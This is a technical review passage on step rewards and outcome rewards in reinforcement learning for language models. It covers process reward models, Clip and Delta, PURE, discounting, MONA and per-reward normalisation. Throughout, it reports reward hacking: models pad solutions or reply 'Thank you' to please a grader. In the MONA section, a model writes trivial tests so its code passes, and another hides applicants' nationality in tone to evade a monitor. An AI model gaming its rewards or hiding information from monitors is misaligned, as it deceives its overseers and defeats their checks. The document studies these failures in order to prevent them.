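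The team also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success after each step instead of the change in that chance. In several training runs, the policy learned to begin every answer with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This empty step scored well because a strong prover was likely to succeed after it, even though the prover was just as likely to succeed before it. According to the main text, these policies only rephrased questions and failed to solve them. In the four printed examples, the policy does go on to attempt a calculation, but three of the four answers are wrong.

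In theory, rewarding the level and rewarding the change should produce the same average update here, because the two rewards differ only by the baseline V_μ(s). But training samples only a few steps, and without the baseline the policy got stuck on the empty opening even though a correct solution would have earned more. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding levels can teach a model to take idle steps, though its examples each contain one idle opening rather than the long padding that Gao's team found.

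### What theory says about step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from steps. They consider a fixed set of trajectories labeled only with total reward, and fit a reward for each step so that the fitted rewards add up to the known totals. They prove that the result can replace real step labels without a large increase in the amount of data. If H is the number of steps, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most proportional to

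H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

N is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. C, which measures how well the data cover the policy, is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so. Keeping the bound constant requires eight times as much data if H doubles and twice as much if C doubles.

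The proof makes several assumptions:

- The trajectories are independent samples from one fixed policy.
- The true step reward is among the candidates.
- The total reward is the sum of the true step rewards.

The last assumption excludes step labels that contain information missing from the outcome, such as a mark against bad reasoning that reached the right answer. The theorem also doesn't cover training in which the policy keeps collecting new data.

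Coverage is a particular problem for language models. In a maze, many trajectories pass through the same square, so a modest data set can cover every move. In a written solution, the state is all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in their first line share no states after that line. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 steps in some solution, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. Learning from step labels has the same problem, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data in both cases.

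Jia and colleagues also prove that any policy's advantage function is safe to use as a step reward, because the expected sum of its advantages along a trajectory equals the true return minus a constant. A policy's Q-function, which measures the level of expected return, is not safe in general. They prove that the policy that maximizes such a reward can lose at least a third of the maximum return.

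Rewarding levels can favor a worse result even when all solutions have the same length. For example, one four-step route might always end in a partial result worth 0.5. Another ends in a full solution worth 1 if the last step is right, but the policy that supplies the scores gets that step right only one time in ten. The levels on the first route are 0.5 at every step, for a total of 2. On the second route, with a correct last step, they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, for a total of 1.3, so rewarding levels favors the partial result. Rewarding changes favors the full solution, because the changes add up to 0.5 minus the starting value on the first route and 1 minus the same starting value on the second.

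The theorem applies when training maximizes the sum of advantages over the whole trajectory, which means each step's credit must include all later changes. The PAV update credits each step only with its own change, so the theorem does not support the claim by Setlur's team that their reward preserves the best policy because it is potential-based. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time after step X and 80% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 30% of the time after X and 90% after Y. With α = 0.5, X scores 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 and Y scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.25, apart from a constant they share. Training then favors Y, although the policy does better after X.

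Including all later changes would restore the guarantee but remove the prover's influence, because the changes would add up to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success before the step, which is only a baseline. So the method is fast because it departs from the theorem. The team allows for this in its analysis, predicting improvement only if the prover's estimates of which steps are good don't conflict too strongly with the policy's.

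### Deducting for risk

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie step scores to the final answer in a different way, called conditional reward modelling. Their grader estimates h(t), the probability that step t puts a so far sound solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer. The reward is

r_t = log(1 − h(t))

and the rewards add up to log S, where S is the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. Since 1 − h(t) is at most 1, no step can earn more than zero. S is the same kind of product that OpenAI's team used to rank finished solutions, so every risky step lowers the total.

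Under this rule, an idle step earns nothing, and a nonsense step that might be an error loses reward. But a breakthrough can't earn more than zero, because the estimated probability of success never rises. The rule also encourages the model to stop early, since a solution with no steps has no deductions. To prevent this, the grader has to give a high h(t) to a last step that leaves the problem unsolved.

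The paper derives the reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential, but it doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end of each episode. The shaping theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy under the original outcome reward remains the best. When training uses no checked answers, the estimate is the entire objective.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several graders, all trained on the same data. The table shows the average of the published scores on six mathematics benchmarks. PQM is a grader trained to rank steps by their chance of success, and PURE avoids summing step scores.

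| Step reward | Without checked answers | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not tested |
| PQM | 36.6% | not tested |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward | 48.5% | 49.7% |

With the ordinary PRM and PQM, rewards rose quickly while the solutions filled with repeated text and accuracy fell. This did not happen with the conditional reward. The grader was also trained for a different objective, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the reward having no positive values. Some of the gaps are also small in absolute terms, such as the 16.7-point lead over PURE on the 2024 AIME, which amounts to five problems. The team also reports that the conditional reward alone performs about as well as training on checked answers, so it may be most useful when no answer key exists.

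### Rewarding only new highs

Rewarding increases in a model's chance of success while ignoring decreases avoids punishing it for exploring a dead end, but the model can then collect extra reward by losing progress and regaining it. Suppose its chance of success starts at 0.1 and moves to 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The increases add up to 1.1, although the chance rose by only 0.8 overall.

| Rule | Step rewards | Total | Total if it falls to 0.2 and recovers once more |
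|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | +0.4, −0.3, +0.3, +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gains only | +0.4, 0, +0.3, +0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| New highs only | +0.4, 0, 0, +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Rewarding gains only repeats the mistake that sent the bicycle agent round in circles. *Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids it by rewarding a step only for the amount by which it exceeds the previous high:

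g_k = max(0, ℓ_k − h_{k−1})

Here ℓ_k is the average log-probability per token that the model itself gives the correct answer after step k, and h_{k−1} is the highest value of ℓ before that step, including its value before the first step. The aim is to prevent what the paper calls "pump-and-dump", in which the model lowers the answer's probability so that it can earn reward for raising it again.

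Rewarding only new highs prevents repeated rewards for the same progress, but it doesn't take rewards back if the solution later goes wrong. A solution that reaches 0.9 and then ends in a wrong answer keeps its 0.8 reward, so a separate outcome reward is needed to penalize the failure, and the training method includes one. The method also adds up each solution's rewards for new highs, normalises the total within the group and gives every reasoning token in the solution the same advantage, so a step that makes progress gets no more credit than one that doesn't.

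The paper compares several ways of combining the scores on 84 solutions to grade-school problems, judging each by its rank correlation with success rates from sampled continuations. The correlation was 0.671 for new highs, 0.670 for the sum of all changes, 0.573 for the sum of levels, and 0.411 for a version that capped the deduction for any drop at 0.1. Rewarding only new highs therefore did no better than rewarding all changes. But no model was trained to exploit these rewards, so the test could not show whether rewarding only new highs stops a model from deliberately lowering its score and raising it again.

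In training, the full method did better than GRPO on most benchmarks, but it also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions. A version without this imitation, which better isolates the effect of the rewards, solved 79.1% of the easiest MATH problems and 35.1% of the hardest, compared with 74.4% and 33.6% for GRPO. These percentages fit a widely used 500-problem subset with 43 problems at the easiest level and 134 at the hardest, so the difference is probably two problems at each level. On the 2025 AIME, the full method solved four problems (13.3%) and the version without imitation solved none.

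The paper also reports that the method tends to produce long solutions. In one example, the model took 19 steps where the GRPO-trained model took 5, and each extra step was another chance for an arithmetic error. Random variation in the scores may contribute to the extra length. If no step makes progress but each score, including the first, varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of all changes averages zero at any length. The total reward for new highs, however, averages about 0.13 after 5 steps and 0.19 after 19, because more measurements produce a higher maximum.

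### When the estimate of progress is wrong

A confident phrase such as "this settles the problem" might raise a grader's estimated probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9 without improving the solution. If each step's reward is the estimate itself, the step with the phrase and every later step earn 0.4 too much for as long as the estimate stays high. If the reward is the change in the estimate, the solution gains the extra 0.4 only once. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the changes across a solution cannot add up to more than 1, whereas Gao's model collected more than 140 points from its padded steps.

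Replacing the last estimate with the checked result removes even this gain from the total. If the answer is wrong, the final change is −0.9, which cancels the 0.4 and all the other gains. But this protects training only if the phrase's credit includes the later deduction. Under the PAV update, the phrase keeps its bonus of 0.4α and the deduction falls on the last step, so the policy has to learn from the outcome term that the phrase is useless. The new-highs rule never makes the deduction. A model might exploit it by listing several possible answers, since writing a correct guess could make the same answer more probable later.

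Setlur and colleagues say that errors in the trained verifier limit their method, and suggest running the prover during training instead of predicting its success. This would remove the learned grader but leave sampling error. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.18. An idle step's apparent progress is the difference between two such measurements, so it has a standard deviation of 0.25, almost as large as the second step's real progress in the opening example. These errors average out over many samples if gains and losses count equally, while a learned grader can make the same mistake every time.

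## Do caps, length penalties and payment only for success work?

Rewarding progress requires an estimate of the chance of success after every step. Simpler repairs keep ordinary step scores in one combined reward but limit how much an agent can gain from them. The table shows seven such repairs applied to the two-route example, where every step that isn't a key or a door scores 0.

| Repair | Short route | Long route | Better route |
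|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 22 | long |
| Clip: subtract 2 from each score and cap the result at 0 | −10 | −26 | short |
| Delta: subtract the next step's score from each score | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Minimum: count only the lowest score | 10 | 10 | neither |
| Length normalisation: divide the step rewards by the number of steps | 10.33 | 10.50 | long |
| Length penalty: subtract 1 per step | 2 | −2 | short |
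| Discount only the outcome reward, with γ = 0.9 | 6.8 | 12.8 | long |
| Give step rewards only after success | 14 | 22 | long |

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues designed Clip and Delta after their model had learned to collect reward from empty steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

With the threshold η = 0.8, a step scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.12 loses 0.68. Without Clip, 34 nonsense steps with an average score of 0.15 earned more than a correct answer, but with Clip they lose 22 points in total. An empty instruction such as "Solve", which the PRM scored 0.93, now gets a reward of 0. Clip therefore removes the reward for padding but doesn't reward brevity, so correct proofs of 12 and 24 lines get the same total reward if every line scores above the threshold. In the maze,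 the short route gets a higher total reward only because ordinary moves score 0, so each one loses 2 points.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. For a solution with K steps:

- r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two
- r′ₖ = rₖ for the second-to-last step
- r′ₖ = 0 for the last step, because the outcome reward already covers it

If four steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the other scores cancel. Both routes in the maze begin with an unrewarded move, so they tie at 10. If the long route began with a rewarded move and the short one did not, the long route would have the higher total, 12 to 10.

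The rewards also cancel from any later point. From the second step onwards they add up to 0.6, the second step's own score. Training therefore credits each step before the last with its own score plus the outcome reward, and adding more steps after it doesn't increase that credit. Despite its name, Delta does not reward progress, so a safe remark scored 0.93 still gets more credit than a difficult calculation scored 0.6. The grader's mistakes also matter, and in the VersaPRM test some wrong solutions had the highest return under Delta.

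The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH test problems after training with each reward.

| Reward during training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome reward + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome reward + both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores added little. With greedy decoding on the 5,000 MATH test problems, the model trained with Delta solved 5 more problems than the model trained on the outcome reward alone. The combined method solved 43 more, and Clip alone solved 14 fewer. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.65 points, nearly as large as the combined method's gain of 0.86 points.

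Results from other models suggest a real but small benefit. Gao's team trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On average, the combined method raised greedy accuracy on MATH by 0.4 points and sampled accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the outcome reward alone. Sampled accuracy improved in all six models and greedy accuracy in five. The share of problems models solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed, so the step scores mostly made models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

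### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from a mismatch between two uses of a PRM. When a PRM selects among finished solutions, it is common to judge each solution by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

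Gₜ = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing. In practice PURE uses a smooth version, which multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest score gets the largest weight. The temperature T, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the lowest score dominates.

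Padding can still raise this total a little. For example, two steps scored 0.9 and 0.8 have a total of 0.83, and adding ten steps scored 0.95 raises it to 0.90. But a mistake scored −0.5 keeps practically all the weight no matter how many good steps surround it, and the total can never exceed the highest step score.

The team trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM trained on OpenAI's PRM800K labels. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

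| Reward during training | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 39.5% |
| Checked answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM, summed scores | about 30% after 80 updates |
| PRM, minimum | 49.3% |
| PRM, minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Summing the step scores made training collapse after 25 updates, with or without checked answers. The PRM scored general remarks about how to approach a problem higher than the calculations that followed, so the model learned to write the remarks and skip the calculations. When trained on the minimum step score instead of the sum, the model performed as well as one trained on checked answers and needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

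Nine tenths of the 53.3% result's 5-point lead over checked answers comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the model solved 33 of 40 problems instead of 24. The mixed reward also did better on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they would not show any later decline.

When the PRM was the only source of reward, accuracy declined later. Around update 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's scores rose. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Some form of reward hacking appeared in every PRM-only experiment. The PRM processes a solution from left to right, so its score for a phrase like "Thank you" could not reflect that no solution followed.

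Taking the minimum favors such short answers, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the PRM independently approves each correct step with a probability of 95%, it approves all ten steps of a correct solution only about 60% of the time, while a one-step answer such as a greeting needs only one approval.

Later results in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) contradict the conclusion by Cheng's team that checking a tenth of the answers largely solves the problem. Gadetsky's team ran PURE's code on the same three models with two new graders. They trained one on the human labels in PRM800K and the other on the same solutions without labels, using the probabilities a language model assigned to marking each step correct or incorrect.

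With the human-labeled grader, all three models learned to write empty or nearly empty answers, even when a tenth of the answers were also checked for correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates. The grader gave empty answers a reward of about 0.65. A correct answer earns 1 when checked, so a model that solves 80% of problems averages only 0.08 per attempt from the checks. An empty answer therefore earns more than an honest attempt whenever the minimum scores of honest solutions average below 0.57.

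The unlabeled grader led to less reward hacking. The two math-specialized models finished training with no sign of it. After about 100 updates, the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, began to write one correct opening sentence and then stop. When asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, it only split the equation into its two cases and received a score of 0.99. So whether the minimum works depends heavily on the grader.

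Cheng's team also got one-step answers when they used the average reward per step as a baseline and subtracted it from every step, which put long solutions at a disadvantage. Suppose the other attempts each have eight steps and a total reward of 0.8, for an average of 0.1 per step. A new attempt with the same total gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if it has one step, but 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8 if it has sixteen. The model learned to put everything into one very long step. The team solved this by using a baseline for each token instead of each step.

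In another run, the team doubled the weight of the step scores while still checking a tenth of the answers. Long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers first appeared at update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365. Withholding the reward from such solutions helped little, because the model learned forms of repetition that the team's detector missed.

*VeriGate* raises another objection to using the minimum or product of step scores as a reward. One wrong grade can determine the reward for the whole solution. On a harder set of problems, the product of a strong PRM's step scores was low for many correct solutions.

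### Charging for length

A length penalty subtracts a constant from each step's reward, and length normalisation divides the sum of step rewards by the number of steps. Gao and colleagues tested both on the solution they had padded by hand, and added a third version that repeats the final sentence, "The answer is: 110". With the length penalty, the versions padded with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step still earned far more than the original. With enough repetitions, the third version earned more than the original under both methods.

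The penalty fails when it is smaller than the score of a repeated step, so a step scored 0.95 remains worth repeating unless the penalty is at least 0.95. If the penalty is 1, no step can earn a positive reward, and the result is identical to Clip with η = 1. But then a difficult solution with ten steps scored 0.7 each loses 3 points. With an outcome reward of 5, the model does better to give up immediately unless the solution has more than a 60% chance of success.

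Normalisation fails because repeating a highly scored sentence raises the average. Adding trivial correct steps had the same effect in the first reward design that Rahman's team tried. In the maze, one step in four earns a reward on the long route and one in six on the short route, so the long route still scores slightly higher.

Discounting also makes length costly. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the case where a correct answer earns 1 at the end and nothing else earns reward. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful solutions have an average length of L, its expected return for γ close to 1 is approximately

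p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

When γ is close enough to 1, differences in p outweigh differences in length. The team proves that the best policy then has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful solutions.

How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time with 300-token solutions, and another succeeds 85% of the time with 200-token solutions. With γ = 0.9999, their returns are 0.87 and 0.83, so training favors the more accurate policy. With γ = 0.999, they are 0.67 and 0.70, so training favors the less accurate one.

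In the experiments, a correct solution with K reasoning tokens earned γᴷ, and a separate reward for correct formatting had no discount.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Length without discount | Length with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 tokens | 109 tokens |
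| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 tokens | 385 tokens |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 tokens | 258 tokens |

Solutions became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. These are averages over three training runs, each evaluated ten times, so they are more reliable than most. However, the team tried several discounts and reported only the one that gave the shortest solutions while matching the undiscounted accuracy in training. Stronger discounts could lower accuracy. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning also reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

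In another test, with Qwen3 1.7B, the strongest discount used 1 − γ = 0.0000005. This reduces the reward for a 500-token solution by only 0.025%, yet solutions became shorter. Group normalisation probably explains this, because it magnifies small differences between otherwise equal attempts.

These results don't carry over to a reward that also includes step rewards. In the two-route example, if the designer discounts the outcome reward but not the step rewards, the short route's outcome reward exceeds the long route's by 10 · (γ¹² − γ²⁴). This difference is at most 2.5 points, at γ ≈ 0.94, while the long route earns 8 more points in step rewards. No discount factor can make the short route better unless the outcome reward is above 32. With an outcome reward of 1,000, γ = 0.99 puts the short route 93 points ahead. Ayoub's team avoids the problem because its formatting reward is given once,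 at the end, and can't grow with length.

### Step rewards only for successful attempts

Another repair gives step rewards only to attempts that succeed. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used it to train a judge that decides which of two long answers is better. Before deciding, the judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. Its reward is

R = R_outcome + λ · R_tool if the decision is right, and 0 if it is wrong

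R_outcome is the reward for a right decision, R_tool is the reward for a suitable choice of search tools, and λ was 0.5. When the team removed the tool reward, the judge avoided searching and became less accurate. When they gave the tool reward whether or not the decision was right, the judge searched too much, both in training and in evaluation. Doubling λ while still giving the tool reward only for right decisions made no significant difference.

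The comparison supports the condition but provides little evidence about accumulation. By the team's figures, the total reward without the condition could not exceed 1.5, so the judge could not have gained unlimited reward by searching. The team attributes the excess to rewarding good tool choices even when the final decision was wrong.

Verma (2026) describes a similar case in *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's account of training a search agent. The first reward had five terms: rewards for a correct answer and for using the retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Between updates 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to look careful without answering correctly. This was not step inflation, because by then it was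 making only about one search per question.

Verma then multiplied the four behavior terms by a factor that depends on the answer:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (behavior terms)

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over this range. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a perfect one. According to Verma, the reward hacking stopped. In a later comparison, a version without the factor got worse but did not collapse, so the factor may matter less than the first run suggests. It also cancels the penalties on completely wrong answers, including those for unnecessary tool calls.

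Verma warns that this method can't help when almost every attempt fails, because the agent then earns no step rewards. This is common on hard problems. *VeriGate* reports that before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had no correct attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder set.

*VeriGate* uses the opposite condition. If a group contains both correct and wrong attempts, only the outcome reward counts, and step scores are used only when every attempt fails. The method raised average accuracy by about 20% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% in a 7-billion-parameter one. However, it credits each step with its own score and all later ones, much as process-supervised GRPO does, so the model still has an incentive to write more steps on problems it can't yet solve.

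Giving step rewards only after success leaves the same incentive on problems the model can solve. Both routes in the maze reach the exit, so their returns stay at 14 and 22. The condition stops an agent from getting more reward by never finishing, because an attempt that doesn't reach the exit now returns 0. However, the agent can still repeat a rewarded step before it finishes.

Some recent methods give step rewards only to successful attempts, in order to rank them. *ReCode* (2025) adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning only when the resulting program passes its tests. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about images by searching, multiplies the outcome reward by a score for how well the agent gathered evidence. Both papers point out that a group of attempts then still provides a learning signal when all of them are correct. In such a group, the step reward alone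 determines the ranking, so if it is a sum over steps, as in the maze, training still favors the long route.

Giving step rewards only when the agent succeeds, and also limiting their sum, removes this preference. If a successful agent receives only the lowest reward among its rewarded steps, both routes return 12, so any per-step penalty makes the short route better.

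## What does it take to keep the two training signals separate?

Caps, penalties and conditions on success all modify a single combined reward. Another approach is to compute separate advantages from the outcome reward and the step rewards, then train on both. Separating them makes no difference if both are computed the same way, because they then add up to the advantage of the combined reward.

### Why separate advantages add up to the same update

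Let Q(s, a) be the average return after action a in state s, and V(s) the average return from s over all the actions the policy might take. If both rewards have the same discount factor, each return is an outcome part plus a step part, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

Q(s, a) = Q_out(s, a) + Q_step(s, a)

V(s) = V_out(s) + V_step(s)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A_out(s, a) + A_step(s, a)

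*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) states the first line for any fixed policy and any weighted sum of rewards. In the two-route example, a policy that takes each route half the time has these advantages at the point where the routes part:

| Signal | Short route | Long route | Baseline | Advantage of short | Advantage of long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
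| Outcome reward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Step rewards | 4 | 12 | 8 | −4 | +4 |
| Sum | 14 | 22 | 18 | −4 | +4 |

Training favors the long route by the same margin either way.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues saw this in practice in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the game's points plus a per-step bonus for unfamiliar screens. One version had a single value head, the part of the network that predicts the return, and another had a head for each reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both rewards, the team expected two heads to help, but the single head did slightly better.

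Keeping the two signals separate can only matter if the step signal has its own discount, baseline, normalisation or set of steps. A separate baseline usually changes only the noise in the gradient. In PURE, it also changed what the model learned, because it was subtracted once per step, which put long solutions at a disadvantage.

### Crediting each step only with its own grade

The step rewards can have a discount factor of 0 while the outcome reward keeps a factor at or near 1. The outcome reward then reaches back to every step, but each grade counts only for the step that earned it. Without a discount on the outcome reward, the advantage at step t is

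Aₜ = [R_out − V_out(sₜ)] + w · [rₜ − r̄(sₜ)]

where r̄(sₜ) is the average grade the policy earns on its next step from that state.

In the maze, neither route starts with a rewarded move, so the first move is worth 10 on both routes. The extra 8 points from the doors no longer influence the choice of route. Any discount on the outcome reward now makes the short route better. At γ = 0.99, its first move is worth 8.95, compared with 7.94 on the long route. When step rewards counted in full toward all earlier moves, no discount on an outcome reward of 10 could make the short route better.

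The same change removes the bonus for long solutions in process-supervised GRPO. In the earlier example with two correct solutions, the opening step had an advantage of 1.41 in the two-step solution and 4.24 in the six-step one. If each step's advantage is only its own normalised score, the opening step has an advantage of 0.71 in both solutions.

Process advantage verifiers and Delta already assign credit this way.

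Discounting the step rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 limits how much padding can add to an early step's credit. If every later step earns b, those steps together add at most γb / (1 − γ), which is b at γ = 0.5 and 9b at γ = 0.9. This limit may still be larger than the outcome reward.

### Why finishing needs a grade too

An agent that gets no credit for later per-step rewards can still prefer a rewarded step to finishing. Suppose it holds a key and stands between the exit and a locked door. Leaving earns the outcome reward of 10. Opening the door first earns 2 immediately and still lets the agent leave for the 10, for a total of 12. The agent therefore opens every door within reach, although it no longer sets out for distant ones.

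As with loops, discounting the outcome reward helps only if the delay lowers it by more than the step reward adds. With γ = 0.99 and an outcome reward of 10, a two-step delay lowers it by about 0.2, far less than the 2 points for the door.

This choice arises when a language model's solution is complete except for the final answer. If another correct line scores 0.9 and the answer line has no grade, writing the extra line first adds 0.9 to the total reward. Delta leaves this incentive in place because it sets the last step's reward to 0. But training with Delta did not collapse, so the incentive may be too weak to do much harm in practice.

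Subtracting the average grade from each step's grade can make the problem worse. If the average is 0.8 and the answer line is ungraded and counts as 0, the model gets −0.8 for finishing and +0.15 for a safe remark graded 0.95.

The remedy is to grade finishing on the same scale as the other steps. In the maze, leaving has to earn a grade above 2 for the agent to prefer it to the door. The grade also has to depend on whether the agent is ready to finish, because a model that always gets a high grade for its last line will learn to stop early on hard problems, where the outcome reward is unlikely anyway. Grades for progress meet both requirements if the checked result replaces the last estimate, since the final grade is then positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one.

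### MONA: optimising each step for its own approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go further and stop the outcome reward from reaching back as well. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training chooses each action only for the reward that directly follows it:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer recognizes each step as good.

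The Google DeepMind team wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent's early action sets up an undeserved later reward. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA limits this incentive to the immediate state, reward and approval. With MONA, the agent may still try to mislead the overseer about the current step.

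In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was based on the fraction of tests it passed. The model was prompted to be a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at such problems for training to show much improvement.

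With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expect the same output, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a hidden set of better tests. With MONA, which used the same grades, the model earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on the hidden tests. The team repeated both versions with ten random seeds.

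Giving only the step grades a discount of 0 would not have stopped the agent from writing easy tests. The grade for the tests was already immediate, and the incentive to make them easy came from the reward for the code, which was also credited to the test-writing step. A separate discount for step grades stops them from accumulating, but it does not stop an agent from manipulating the outcome reward.

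The second experiment used simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, the model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an application made this model's decisions much worse, while the MONA model's decisions hardly changed.

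The hidden code came back when the team based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and graded the summary by the result. The trained model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy. This is a problem for process reward models trained on sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd, because their scores also come from another model's results. Farquhar and colleagues rule out using such scores as approval.

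The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is closer to the maze. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every other move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted the final rates from the team's published PPO data:

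| Training method | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already behaved as intended, which makes the task much easier than most real ones. When Farquhar's team added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to complete the task, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera. Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned one. The best version never blocked the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so this result may reflect only too little training.

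MONA misses good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. If the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would collect afterward, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert, but ordinary reinforcement learning usually earns more reward.

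The method also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test results. An agent could still find a multi-step hack by accident. Farquhar's team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring.

### Normalising each reward separately

Group normalisation breaks the additivity rule, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the rewards together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out what this does to a sum of several rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

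σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is that of the sum. The reward that varies most therefore dominates training. If half the attempts earn an outcome reward of 1, its standard deviation is 0.5. A sum of step rewards with a standard deviation of 2 would then have a correlation of 0.97 with the advantage, and the outcome reward only 0.24. Step sums can easily vary this much when solutions differ in length.

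In one of the paper's experiments, a Llama model was trained to translate English into readable Japanese. Its reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One output was a simple English sentence with a readability score of 0.99.

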